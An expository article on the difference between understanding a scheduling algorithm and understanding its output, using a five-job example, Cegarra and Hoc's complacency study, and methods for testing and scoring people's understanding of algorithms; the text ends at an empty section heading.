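# Algorithm comprehensibility and result comprehensibility in decision support, and how to test each

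## Understanding the algorithm and understanding its result

A decision-support algorithm proposes a decision to a human operator, who can accept, change or reject it and is responsible for the final decision. Algorithm comprehensibility is how well the operator can understand the way the algorithm produces its proposals, including which constraints it ignores. Result comprehensibility is how well the operator can understand a given proposal as displayed, which depends on how closely it fits what the display leads them to expect. The distinction comes from production scheduling, where Cegarra and Hoc (2008), in *The Role of Algorithm and Result Comprehensibility of Automated Scheduling on Complacency*, asked how each property affects people who have to repair machine-made schedules.

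Decision support is also used in forecasting. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) describes how most organisations generate their sales or demand forecasts automatically and then adjust them by hand. The manager with a forecast, much like the planner with a schedule, has to judge whether a proposal is any good when it comes from a procedure they did not write.

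### Schedules, and why people still repair them

A production schedule fixes which machine works on which job, and when. Each job has a duration and usually a due time, and may consist of several operations that must follow one another on different machines. The number of possible schedules grows very fast with the number of jobs. Five jobs can run on one machine in 120 orders, and ten jobs can run in 3,628,800. Guerin (2012), in *Gestion de contraintes et expertise dans les stratégies d'ordonnancement*, a French thesis on how people schedule, classes scheduling problems as NP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Some simple cases, including the one worked through below, are easy. The difficulty of the larger problems is a large part of the appeal of using a computer to schedule.

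Planners commonly read a schedule from a Gantt chart, which has time on one axis and machines or jobs on the other. Each operation is a bar whose length is proportional to its duration. Guerin describes both the format with one row per job and the format with one row per machine. With one row per job, the planner can follow each job but cannot see how the machines are being used. Manufacturing planners care a lot about which machine is free, so they use one row per machine. The bars in each row then stand end to end, and the planner can see both the load on each machine and the sequence of operations. The chart has no bars for due dates, so the planner has to find them elsewhere.

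Even a good algorithm leaves work for the planner, because machines break down, customers change their minds, and the algorithm uses only the data and constraints it was given. Guerin cites a definition by McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott in which the scheduler must satisfy many conflicting goals, some of them unstated, using information that may be incomplete, ambiguous, out of date or wrong. Cegarra and Hoc report a common suggestion that the machine should build the schedule and the human should handle rescheduling, which means repairing an existing schedule after a fault or disruption. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025) describes a user study of schedule repair in which participants had to improve a suboptimal or unworkable schedule, with or without a tool that offered explanations. The researchers recorded how long each repair took and whether the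 new schedule passed the tool's checks.

An operator who repairs schedules starts from the machine's proposal and may rely on it too heavily. Complacency is accepting the proposal without adequate checking, even when the operator knows the machine's limits. Cegarra and Hoc point to several studies in which expert operators did this. Definitions vary, but *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a complacency questionnaire, finds three elements in most of them: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. An operator who accepts a correct schedule after checking it adequately is therefore not complacent. Distinguishing such an operator from a complacent one in an experiment is a separate problem.

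The same paper reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly when nothing explains the aid's behaviour. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) adds that complacency occurs when the operator has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A planner on the telephone about a missing part, with a schedule of the usual good quality waiting on the screen, meets both conditions.

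### Five jobs and four combinations

A constructed example, small enough to check by hand, shows how an algorithm and its result can differ in comprehensibility. One machine has five jobs to run, numbered in order of due time. The table gives the finishing times for two possible orders, 1-2-3-4-5 and 3-1-2-4-5.

| Job | Duration (hours) | Due at hour | Finish in 1-2-3-4-5 | Finish in 3-1-2-4-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
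| 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

On a bare Gantt chart, with one column per hour and the job number in place of a coloured bar, they look like this:

```
Hour         1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14
1-2-3-4-5    1  1  1  2  2  3  3  3  3  4  4  4  5  5
3-1-2-4-5    3  3  3  3  1  1  1  2  2  4  4  4  5  5
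```

The job orders 1-2-3-4-5 and 3-1-2-4-5 both finish at hour 14 with no late jobs, but only 1-2-3-4-5 follows the due dates. A planner who expects the most urgent jobs to be furthest left will understand it immediately. In 3-1-2-4-5, the first job is not due until hour 12, yet it comes before jobs due at hours 8 and 9. The planner can't tell from the chart whether this is deliberate or a mistake.

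(The two orders are not equal in every respect. If the machine loses its first hour, 1-2-3-4-5 still has no late job, while in 3-1-2-4-5 job 2 slips to hour 10 and misses its due time. Anyone who used this pair in an experiment on rescheduling would have to deal with that.)

Either order could come from a rule simple enough for a planner to carry out by hand. The due-date rule runs the job with the earliest due date first, which gives 1-2-3-4-5. The split rule divides the jobs by due date into the first three and the last two, then runs the longest job first within each group, which gives 3-1-2-4-5.

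Either order could also come from a search. Suppose a program goes through all 120 orders and keeps the 20 with no late job. It then needs a rule for choosing among them. Choosing the lowest possible job number at each position gives 1-2-3-4-5, while choosing the longest possible job at each position gives 3-1-2-4-5. Under the second rule, job 3 goes first because it is the longest and can go there without making any job late. Jobs 1 and 4 are the next longest, but if job 4 went second, job 1 would finish at hour 10, two hours late, so job 1 has to go second. The same kind of check determines the remaining positions.

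That makes four combinations. The table assumes that the planner has a full description of the algorithm and expects to see urgent jobs first.

| | High algorithm comprehensibility | Low algorithm comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|
| High result comprehensibility (1-2-3-4-5) | Due-date rule | Search, ties go to the lowest job number |
| Low result comprehensibility (3-1-2-4-5) | Split rule | Search, ties go to the longest possible job |

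Within each row the picture on the screen is the same, so a planner who understands the picture still cannot be certain which algorithm produced it. The difference between the algorithms can show when the input changes. Suppose the customer for job 2 agrees to wait until hour 15. The due-date rule now gives 1-3-4-2-5. The search that goes by job number still gives 1-2-3-4-5, because that order still has no late job and the search never used due dates to order the jobs. Its first schedule was in due-date order only because the job numbers happened to follow the due dates. A planner who had inferred the due-date rule from that schedule would predict the new one incorrectly.

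Understanding the algorithm does not guarantee an understandable result either. A planner who knows the split rule can explain every position in 3-1-2-4-5, but the order still conflicts with what the planner expects to see on a Gantt chart. The planner also knows that the rule does not check whether a job is late. If job 1 took half an hour longer, job 2 would finish at hour 9.5, and the rule would still produce the same order. Knowing this is useful to someone who has to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

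A planner who knows the split rule understands 3-1-2-4-5 in the everyday sense. Cegarra and Hoc use "result comprehensibility" more narrowly, to mean that the result respects the scheduler's expectations about the "discourse rules" of the display. These are roughly the conventions by which people read it, for example that the first item is the most pressing. A planner who has to recall the split rule and work through it again has understood the schedule through the algorithm, which takes effort. After a few months of such schedules, the planner's expectations may change, and 3-1-2-4-5 would then look normal.

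So result comprehensibility depends on the operator as much as on the proposal. A planner whose factory always runs long jobs first might find 3-1-2-4-5 the more natural of the two. Experts don't reliably agree on what a good answer is either. Guerin, who treats scheduling as a kind of design problem, cites an experiment by Bisseret, Figeac-Letang and Falzon in which six designers given the same brief for a road junction produced six different solutions. The scheduling example assumes that operators expect urgent jobs to come first, and an experimenter would have to find out whether real operators do.

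The label "low algorithm comprehensibility" also needs some care. The search can be described in a sentence or two, and a planner who has heard the description knows that the search allows a late job only when one is unavoidable. But the planner cannot carry out the search themselves. Machine learning researchers have terms for this difference, although they use them loosely.

### Where transparency and interpretability overlap with the two properties

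The nearest established term to algorithm comprehensibility is algorithmic transparency. In a passage that Feddersen quotes from *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust*, Seong and Bisantz (2008) define it as the degree to which operators know the "inner workings or logic" of an automated system, knowledge that is meant to help them understand it. Both terms describe the operator's grasp of the system rather than the information the software makes available. But operators can know something about a system's logic without understanding it. For example, a planner may know that the search favors long jobs and still be unable to predict a single schedule.

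In practice, the term also comes to mean disclosure, or what operators are told about an algorithm. Feddersen's own experiment made a forecasting program more transparent by changing the screen to show the parts that add up to each forecast: the trend level, the weekly and yearly cycles, and special events. Only a test of the people using the screen can show whether they understood the algorithm any better.

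Other writers use the term "algorithmic transparency" differently. Lipton's influential *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) uses it only for the learning algorithm, the procedure that trains a model. A linear model has it because training can be proven to converge on a single solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) takes its categories partly from Lipton but applies the term to models whose mathematical process from input to output can be fully inspected. The five-job search would meet that definition because anyone could read its code, but this might not improve the planner's understanding. When a study reports varying algorithmic transparency, readers therefore have to check which of these properties it varied.

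Lipton's simulatability is closer to what an operator needs. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. The due-date rule and the split rule meet this test, but the search does not, because a person would have to work out finishing times for 120 orders. For decision trees, Lipton distinguishes the size of the model from the length of the calculation, since the whole tree may be huge while the path to any one prediction is short. The search, by contrast, is short to state but long to run. An operator can learn from the statement which constraints the machine respects, but to foresee how the schedule will change after a breakdown, the operator must be able to run the procedure, at least roughly.

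Lipton also warns against judging how comprehensible a model is by its family. An unwieldy list of rules or a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The due-date rule has high algorithm comprehensibility because it is a single short rule, but a scheduling program with four hundred such rules would not have it, even if each rule were simple.

Explanations can also be global or local. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes global interpretability as understanding how a trained model makes its predictions and which of its parts influence them most. A local explanation gives reasons for one individual prediction. Global interpretability corresponds fairly well to algorithm comprehensibility, but local explanation is not a good match for result comprehensibility, because a result can be comprehensible without any reasons. For example,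 a planner can understand the result 1-2-3-4-5 without ever having heard how the machine produced it.

Contrastive explanations, which say why one outcome occurred instead of another, illustrate the gap. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) generates them for scheduling from a graph of how the constraints relate, and tests the method on a university degree-planning problem and standard project-scheduling benchmarks. In the five-job example, a planner might ask why job 4 does not come second in 3-1-2-4-5, and the answer would be that job 1 would then be two hours late. The planner has learned something true about this schedule and one constraint, but the schedule is unchanged and job 3 still comes before more urgent work. Whether such answers help people in practice is open, since the paper leaves a user study for future work.

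The best counterpart to result comprehensibility is explicability, a concept from research on robots and automated planning. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, define it as how close a plan is to what an observer who knows the goal expects. In their example, the observer expects a robot on a grid to go straight to the goal. The robot may take a detour because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall, but an observer who does not know about the arm finds the detour inexplicable. The order 3-1-2-4-5 puts the planner in a similar position. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) gives a yes-or-no version, in which behaviour is explicable if it is one of the plans the human would have expected.

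In the literature on explicability, the expectation comes from the observer's picture of the agent. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) treats explicability as one way of handling the mismatch between what the human knows about the robot and the robot's actual model or plans. In result comprehensibility, the expectation comes from the conventions of the display, so redrawing a chart could change how comprehensible the result is even if the schedule stays the same.

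Chakraborti and colleagues also distinguish explicability from predictability. The distinction applies to schedules too, because a planner can find a schedule acceptable without having been able to predict it. Predictability reduces the number of plans the observer has to consider. A planner who expects jobs in due-date order has only one order to consider. A planner who expects only that no job will be late would accept any of 20 orders, but could not have said beforehand which one it would be.

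The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an American expert committee, distinguishes display transparency from explainability. This distinction resembles the one between understanding a result and understanding an algorithm, but does not match it. Display transparency is a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. It covers far more than whether a result fits expectations, including the system's goals, its confidence and what it is likely to do next. A screen could show all of this for the order 3-1-2-4-5 and leave the order as surprising as before. Explainability gives the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation after the fact. It can apply to a single recommendation as well as to the general method, so it bears on both properties.

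The committee draws this distinction because people under time pressure mostly cannot absorb an extended explanation. In its opinion, explanations mainly improve the operator's mental model for later occasions, while decisions in the moment rely on the display. Rescheduling after a breakdown is often done under time pressure, so the planner has to rely on the chart and any knowledge of the algorithm gained beforehand.

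## The 2008 scheduling experiment that separated the two

In *The Role of Algorithm and Result Comprehensibility of Automated Scheduling on Complacency*, Cegarra and Hoc studied how well people rescheduled and related this to complacency. They concluded that result comprehensibility is necessary for good production performance and for limiting complacency, but that algorithm comprehensibility led to poor performance, which they attributed to the "very high cost of understanding the algorithm".

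The wording of the article's abstract leaves the second conclusion open to two quite different interpretations. The abstract also gives no figures and does not identify the algorithms, the participants or the measure of complacency. It supports a claim about the direction of the effects but not about their size.

### Who builds the schedule and who repairs it

Guerin describes attempts in the 1980s to reduce or remove the planner's role, on the view that the human was the weak link. Some of these attempts relied on expert systems, programs that imitated the rules of thumb of human schedulers. These systems went out of date when the factory's technology or organisation changed. Researchers and manufacturers have since accepted that people have to take part, which leaves the question of who does what.

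Cegarra and Hoc examined a common division of labour, in which the machine builds the schedule and the human repairs it. According to Guerin, their 2004 work with Nasser Mebarki, *Human Operator Support for Manufacturing Workshops Scheduling*, proposed a different one, in which the operator makes the final scheduling decision and the machine calculates its consequences. This arrangement does not require a machine proposal, which the operator might accept too easily.

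In 2006, Cegarra and Hoc presented a paper on complacency in automated scheduling at an ergonomics congress. Its title mentioned only algorithm comprehensibility, while the title of the 2008 article mentioned both algorithm and result comprehensibility.

### How an algorithm can hide a constraint

The abstract defines result comprehensibility by describing an algorithm that has it, but defines algorithm comprehensibility by describing one that lacks it, whose complexity "hides some important constraints".

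A constraint may be hidden because the algorithm leaves it out. Gacias Pastor's French thesis on vehicle routing, *Une approche interdisciplinaire pour l'ordonnancement des transports* (2010), which Cegarra co-supervised, describes a system for planning milk deliveries in New Zealand. The system could not account for every constraint, so its algorithms sometimes proposed routes that nobody could carry out. A dispatcher who knew which constraints were missing would know what to check, but the missing constraints are harder to identify when the algorithm is more complicated.

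An algorithm may also satisfy a constraint that the operator cannot see. In the five-job example, the chart doesn't show why the search put job 1 ahead of job 4, so an operator who swapped them during a repair could make job 1 late without realising it.

### Why a familiar-looking schedule might get more checking

Cegarra and Hoc's first finding was that complacency was harder to limit without result comprehensibility. One could reasonably have expected the opposite, because operators may trust a schedule that looks right and so check it less.

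Later research on how people schedule suggests an explanation. Guerin, whose thesis Hoc supervised, distinguishes constraints from objects. A constraint is a relation between variables that the scheduler has in mind, such as the rule that job 2 must finish by hour 9. An object is something visible on the display that shows a constraint being met, such as a bar on a Gantt chart. Guerin hypothesises that experts can work directly with the objects and need to think through the underlying constraints only when necessary. He also cites several studies in which expert production schedulers recognised meaningful patterns, much as chess experts do with board positions.

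If this is right, a planner can check a conventional schedule largely by looking at it, because exceptions stand out. When a schedule breaks the conventions throughout, every bar is a possible exception, and the planner has to go back to the constraints. Checking then takes much more effort, and the planner is more tempted to accept the proposal. Looking will not catch every fault, however. If someone enters the wrong due date for a job, the due-date rule will still produce a schedule that looks normal.

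A single experiment also cannot justify the word "necessary". It can show at most that operators did badly in every tested condition that lacked result comprehensibility, but some other aid, such as a list of late jobs beside the chart, might have helped them just as much.

Cegarra and Hoc "related" the quality of rescheduling to complacency, which could mean that they measured complacency separately and compared the two, or that they inferred it from poor repairs. If they inferred it, the effects on performance and complacency would be largely the same observation, and the explanation in terms of checking would have less support.

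### What "the cost of understanding" could mean

Taken literally, the second finding is that operators did worse with algorithms they could understand. An operator who has a chance of working out an algorithm may try to, though they would not have bothered with a completely opaque one. Trying takes time and attention away from repairing the schedule.

The other reading follows the abstract's definition. If "algorithm comprehensibility" means the problem that complexity hides constraints, then the operators did badly because the algorithms were too hard to understand, and a factory should look for a simpler one. On the literal reading, a factory might instead discourage planners from studying the algorithm while they repair a schedule.

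The literal reading has the grammar of the sentence on its side, but it makes the high cost puzzling. An algorithm that is easy to understand should be cheap to understand. *Measuring algorithmic interpretability* (2022) builds this into a formula for the cognitive complexity of an algorithm, *a*, for a group of users, *u*:

CC(*a*, *u*) = Σ e^CL(*n*)

The sum runs over all the operations *n* in a representation of the algorithm suited to those users, and CL(*n*) is the load of each operation. A higher total means lower interpretability. Because the formula is exponential, one operation with a load of 3 adds more to the total than seven operations with a load of 1 (20.1 against 19.0). Users' prior knowledge also matters, because people can only understand a step if they already have a mental schema for it.

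On this measure, an algorithm that takes a lot of effort to understand has low comprehensibility by definition, which favours the second reading. The literal reading works only if "comprehensible" means that operators can understand the algorithm eventually, however much effort it takes. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact* (2026) instead proposes a measure based on description length for an algorithm's intended behaviour, which would rate even the five-job search as simple.

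Hoc's other work makes the literal reading more plausible. Guerin cites a 2007 paper by Hoc and Amalberti on people in charge of changing situations that they only partly control. These operators look for a compromise between performing satisfactorily and keeping mental effort acceptable. If they put a lot of effort into the algorithm, they have less left for the schedule.

Extra effort can also improve performance. Guerin describes a study by Roth, Bennett and Woods in which technicians used a machine to help diagnose a fault in electromechanical equipment. Technicians who also made their own diagnosis performed better than those who did not, because they selected the relevant information to give the machine. Their extra effort went into understanding the fault, whereas a planner who studies a scheduling algorithm is working on something other than the schedule.

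The combination of the two properties could also be responsible. The abstract describes algorithms as having result comprehensibility "or" algorithm comprehensibility, so Cegarra and Hoc may have compared an algorithm that had only the first property with one that had only the second. If so, operators using the second algorithm would have faced unfamiliar-looking schedules that they could understand only by working through the algorithm, which would have taken a lot of effort. In the five-job example, this would be like comparing the search by job number with the split rule and leaving out the due-date rule, which has both properties.

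Comparing two algorithms that produce the same schedules, one easy to understand and one hard, would help to decide between the readings. Operators should make better repairs with the hard algorithm if the literal reading is right, and with the easy one if the second is right. The 2008 finding is weak evidence against explaining algorithms to operators, because it supports that conclusion only on the literal reading. Even on that reading, working out an algorithm alone may take an operator far more effort than following a good explanation.

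### What one task and one set of algorithms can show

One experiment is enough to show that algorithm comprehensibility and result comprehensibility can have different effects. A general claim that making a decision-support system more comprehensible will help its operators is therefore doubtful unless it specifies what they are supposed to comprehend. It is harder to judge how far the pattern extends, because algorithms that differ in comprehensibility usually differ in other ways too, including how easy their schedules are to repair.

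The findings also depend on what the participants expected to see. In earlier research on train timetabling at SNCF, the French national railway, Cegarra found that experts used very different strategies and organised their knowledge differently. Guerin reports similar variation from studies of other planners. Averaging across participants could hide these differences.

Operators put most of the effort into understanding an algorithm at the beginning, while the benefits can continue for years. A short experiment would measure nearly all of that effort but very little of the benefit. A planner who has used the program daily for months might do better with a comprehensible algorithm even if a newcomer does worse.

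Finally, schedulers repairing a schedule at work can change some of the constraints as well as move jobs around. Guerin cites field research in which they used machines in non-standard ways, changed the size of production batches and renegotiated delivery dates with customers. In a task with fixed due dates, a planner could not make use of knowing that the customer for job 2 would accept a later delivery. Understanding which constraints the algorithm respects may be more useful when the planner can change some of them.

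### Later work on designing scheduling algorithms

Cegarra and Hoc later worked with Wout van Wezel on how developers choose what to automate. *Allocating Functions to Human and Algorithm in Scheduling* (van Wezel, Cegarra and Hoc, 2010) argues that developers automate as much of the task as possible and generally ignore the person who will use the algorithm, and that nobody investigates beforehand whether people can or will use it. Specialists in cognitive ergonomics have methods for dividing work between people and machines, but, as they note in the chapter, most of that research concerns systems with time pressure and serious safety risks. Guerin also takes from the chapter the point that the functions depend on one another, so a designer cannot simply list them and assign each to whichever party does it better. For example, the way the machine builds a schedule affects how hard the schedule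 is to repair.

Hoc also contributed to a framework for designing scheduling support. In *Design of scheduling algorithms*, Riezebos, Hoc and colleagues begin by observing that manufacturers have adopted very few of the many published scheduling methods. They suggest that the designers of support systems represent the scheduling process inadequately, so their algorithms may not address planners' actual problems. In their framework, designers first examine the people, the organisation and the technical side of the scheduling situation. In a companion chapter on three design projects, Riezebos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the algorithms were developed without a detailed study of the intended users' skills.

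Gacias Pastor's thesis offers a more concrete way to deal with hidden constraints. He criticises several vehicle-routing systems that give the operator a single solution and no tools for changing it. In one, built for an animal-feed distributor, the operator could not add a new depot because the designers had not provided for one. His own system lets the operator change the constraints. Some of its algorithms build routes, and others check whether a decision is feasible. When no solution exists, its tools guide the operator towards constraints to relax.

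Gacias Pastor divides the work this way because people are good at finding compromises between criteria but very poor at keeping track of many constraints. If the constraints are on the screen and the machine checks each change against them, the operator can repair a plan without first understanding the search that produced it. This would avoid much of the burden that Cegarra and Hoc described, on either reading of their result. The operator would still have to notice any constraint missing from the model.

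## Testing whether people understand the algorithm

An experimenter can test whether people understand an algorithm by asking them questions they can answer only if they know how it works. The experimenter first decides what the operator needs to understand, then writes the questions, tries them out on a few people and scores the answers. The experimenter also records how long people took to reach that understanding.

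### Four levels of understanding

Understanding an algorithm can mean being able to state its procedure, predict its output on a new case, say how the output would change if an input changed, or name the constraints it ignores. The table has a sample question for each level, with the correct answers for two of the algorithms from the five-job example. The questions about output use a smaller case so that the answers are easy to check. Job 1 takes 2 hours and is due at hour 9, job 2 takes 4 hours and is due at hour 5, and job 3 takes 1 hour and is due at hour 7.

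| Level | Sample question | Due-date rule | Search by job number |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the procedure | How does the program choose the order? | Earliest due date first | It finds every order with no late job, then takes the lowest possible job number at each position |
| Predict the output | What order will it give for the three jobs? | 2-3-1 | 2-1-3 |
| Say what a change does | What if job 1 takes 3 hours instead of 2? | Still 2-3-1 | Changes to 2-3-1 |
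| Name what it ignores | What does it leave out when it chooses the order? | Durations, and anything outside its data, such as a late delivery of material | Only things outside its data |

The search can't put job 1 first, because job 2 would then be late. It puts job 2 first and job 1 second, which still lets job 3 finish on time. If job 1 took an hour longer, job 3 would finish at hour 8 in that order, an hour late, so the search would have to run job 3 before job 1.

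The search can be described briefly but takes a long time to run, so the same planner could do well at stating the procedure and naming what it ignores, but badly on every task involving its output. With the due-date rule, the planner would probably do well on all of these tasks. A test that only asked people to describe the algorithm would miss this difference, and so would one that used only three-job cases, because three jobs have just six possible orders. Cases about as large as the ones operators handle at work are better.

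Research on explaining AI systems uses similar categories. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) lists fact questions, which test memory for terms; simulation questions, which ask people to predict what a system will do; and articulation questions, which ask for an explanation in the person's own words. It combines them in a new test of how well people understand fairness metrics. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which a person estimates the AI's prediction for a given case, from counterfactual simulation, in which the person changes an attribute to get a different prediction. Counterfactual simulation is harder than predicting the effect of a given change, because people have to find the change themselves.

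Scores on these tasks can differ a lot. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that recommend things to groups, participants were less accurate on counterfactuals than on predictions and took longer over them, about 113 seconds each compared with about 50. The paper suggests that for counterfactuals they had to run the model in their heads several times in a row, and recommends measuring understanding with a variety of tasks.

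None of these categories specifically covers constraints that an algorithm ignores. A question about whether an attribute affects the output comes close, but some constraints, such as a late delivery of material, are not among the inputs. Knowing which constraints the algorithm ignores matters a great deal to an operator who has to catch its mistakes, and Cegarra and Hoc refer to this level in their abstract when they describe complexity that hides constraints. An operator who also repairs schedules needs to know what a change will do, but few operators need to recite the procedure.

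### Writing the questions

People can often answer questions about an algorithm from common sense. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) addressed this in an online experiment on university admissions. Their algorithm was a linear model that used fifteen attributes of an applicant to reach one of four decisions, from strong reject to strong accept. Most people would guess that a higher grade average helps without having learned anything about the model, so the researchers hid the names of three attributes and asked, for example, what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. Participants could answer such questions only from what they had seen the algorithm do.

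A scheduling test has the same problem. "Which job will the program run first?" is a poor question about the due-date rule, because a planner who expects urgent jobs to come first will get it right without knowing the rule. A better question is what happens in the five-job example if job 4 takes 6 hours instead of 3. The order stays the same because the rule ignores durations, even though jobs 4 and 5 now each finish an hour late. Someone who thinks the program minimizes the number of late jobs might expect it to move job 4 to the end, which would leave only one job late.

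This question would not work for the search, because the description of the search doesn't cover cases where every order has a late job. That happens here because the five jobs now take 17 hours and the last due time is hour 16. The experimenter has to check that each question has a definite answer for the algorithm being tested.

Some changes are useful because they distinguish algorithms that otherwise produce the same order. The split rule and the search that favours long jobs both give 3-1-2-4-5. If job 5 takes 4 hours instead of 2, the split rule puts it ahead of job 4, which then finishes two hours late. The search keeps the old order, and no job is late. Planners who expect the split rule to keep the old order may be assuming that it checks for lateness, and asking them to explain their answer would show whether they are.

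The job numbers can also reveal the answer. In the five-job example they are in due-date order, so a planner who counts from 1 to 5 will correctly predict both the due-date rule and the search by job number. Shuffling the numbers prevents this.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues handled prior knowledge differently in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016). They studied classification trees, which sort cases into classes through a series of questions, and chose trees about animals because everyone knows roughly the same things about animals. This gives specialists no advantage, but participants can answer some questions from what they already know about amphibians rather than from the tree. Hiding names avoids that problem but makes the task less natural.

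Participants should not be able to look up the answer. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), the researchers hid an AI's decisions during 20 trials in which participants predicted them from explanations. The paper treats the score as a measure of the ability to predict, which is only one part of understanding. In a scheduling test, the experimenter would hide the new schedule and take away any working copy of the program.

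*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* warns that multiple choice can overestimate understanding, because people may guess or recognise an answer they could not have produced. Planners can instead write out the whole order of jobs. With five jobs there are 120 possible orders, so a blind guess will almost always be wrong.

### Trying the questions out

Two small groups are enough for a first trial of the test. People who know the algorithm well should answer nearly every question correctly, and if they don't, there may be a problem with the wording or the answer key. People who have never seen the algorithm should do no better than guessing.

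Cheng and colleagues' main experiment included a group of the second kind, which saw only a list of the attributes the algorithm considers. These participants still answered 4.6 of the 12 questions correctly on average. Some of that is luck, since a random guess on a question with three possible answers is right a third of the time. The score is still a useful baseline for the groups that received real help.

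Outside reviewers can find other faults. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, an earlier paper by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues on the design of their survey, reports that a psychologist and two data-mining experts reviewed the survey, and that fifteen students then tried the first task. In the final version, participants also had to answer a practice question correctly before starting each new type of task. Without that step, a wrong answer might only mean that the person had misread the instructions.

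An experimenter who compares two algorithms often needs different questions for each, and one set may be easier than the other. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) had a similar problem when it compared people who had programmed with a chatbot and people who had used a coding agent, which does more of the work itself. A language model wrote questions about each person's own code, and the researchers checked whether the answers marked correct appeared in the code and the wrong ones did not. Among the types of question they could check this way, between 94% and 100% passed, with nearly equal rates in the two groups. The check is easier for schedules because the experimenter can run the algorithm and see what it produces.

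### Scoring the answers

Someone who knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. The usual correction for guessing is

corrected score = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

where *p* is the proportion of correct answers and *k* is the number of options. With four options, 70% correct becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60. With two options, the same 70% becomes only (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* shows why this matters. Its participants were most accurate when they had to detect errors, but those questions had two possible answers, while the others had at least four.

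The correction assumes that people either know the answer or choose at random. Someone who can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, so the corrected score will be too high. A score clearly below zero usually means that people have learned a wrong rule and are applying it consistently.

Short tests give unreliable scores for individuals. On 20 questions with four options each, a person who guesses every answer has about a 4% chance of getting nine or more right. It takes many more questions to say with confidence that one planner understands an algorithm better than another, although a group's average score can be fairly precise.

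*Razumljivost baz znanja kot dejavnik učinkovitosti ekspertnih sistemov za podporo odločanju* (Vizjak Pavšič, Musek and Rajkovič, 1995), a Slovenian study, used a simpler index to test 266 students and school pupils on rules from DEX, an expert system that supports decisions such as choosing a manager or allocating housing loans. Each person saw the rules in one of four formats and answered multiple-choice questions about them. The index was the number of right answers minus wrong ones, divided by the total. Decision trees scored 0.55, tables of condensed rules 0.32, three-dimensional graphs 0.26, and percentage weights for each criterion −0.07.

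A score of zero on this index means that half the answers were right. Guessing would produce that score only if every question had two options, so the −0.07 for weights, or about 46% correct, does not show that people did worse than chance. The weights also left out much of the detail in the other formats, which Vizjak Pavšič and colleagues think largely explains the low score.

Free descriptions of the algorithm need a marking scheme. For the search by job number, a planner might get one point each for saying that the search considers all the orders, that it rejects those with late jobs, and how it chooses among the rest. Two people should mark the answers independently, without knowing which condition each planner was in. The scores for the four levels should stay separate, because averaging them would hide the pattern that the search is likely to produce.

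### Recording how long it took

Time is the simplest measure of the effort of understanding, which Cegarra and Hoc blamed for poor performance. An experimenter should record how long people study the algorithm separately from how long they take to answer. A planner who studies for twenty minutes and then answers at once has made that effort only once, while one who has to work everything out again for each question will have to keep doing so on the job.

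Cheng and colleagues combined the two times, but their experiment still shows how much the cost can vary. They randomly assigned 199 participants to the attribute list or to one of four interfaces. White-box interfaces showed how the weighted attributes added up to a decision, while black-box interfaces showed only the inputs and the decision. In the interactive versions, people could change an applicant's attributes and see the result. In the static versions, they could only look through a fixed set of examples. These are the averages for each group, worked out from the paper's regression results:

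| Interface | Correct answers out of 12 | Self-rated understanding, 1 to 7 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute list only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Static black-box | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Static white-box | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive black-box | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Interactive white-box | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

People who used any interface except the static black-box one scored significantly higher than people who saw only the attribute list. Cheng and colleagues report an advantage of 2.06 questions for interactive over static interfaces and 1.09 for white-box over black-box. Those figures are larger than the differences in the table, apparently because the baseline for both comparisons included the attribute-list group. Comparing the four interfaces directly gives advantages of about 1.6 and 0.7 questions.

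The interactive groups also spent over four minutes longer than the static groups, so it is unclear whether they learned more from being able to change the inputs or from spending longer on the task. Compared with the attribute list group, the static white-box group gained 1.3 correct answers in 2.7 extra minutes, which is slightly more per extra minute than the interactive white-box group's 2.9 answers in 7.1 minutes. An experiment that gave every group the same amount of time could help separate the two explanations.

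Time is also useful when nearly everyone answers correctly, because it can still show which trees are harder. Piltaver and colleagues gave participants 98 questions, and 52 of the 69 people who started finished them. In one task, participants classified an animal by following the tree, and 97.6% of the answers were right. Going further down the tree to reach an answer slowed people significantly in 13 of 18 comparisons but had no effect on accuracy. This distance mattered more than the size of the tree, which fits Lipton's point that a huge tree can still have short paths.

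Answer times for different types of question are harder to compare. Participants took 27 seconds on average to say which attributes would have to change to put an animal in another class, compared with 18 seconds to classify it. Part of the difference arose because the first question took several mouse clicks to answer and the second took only one.

### Who takes the test, and how they see the algorithm

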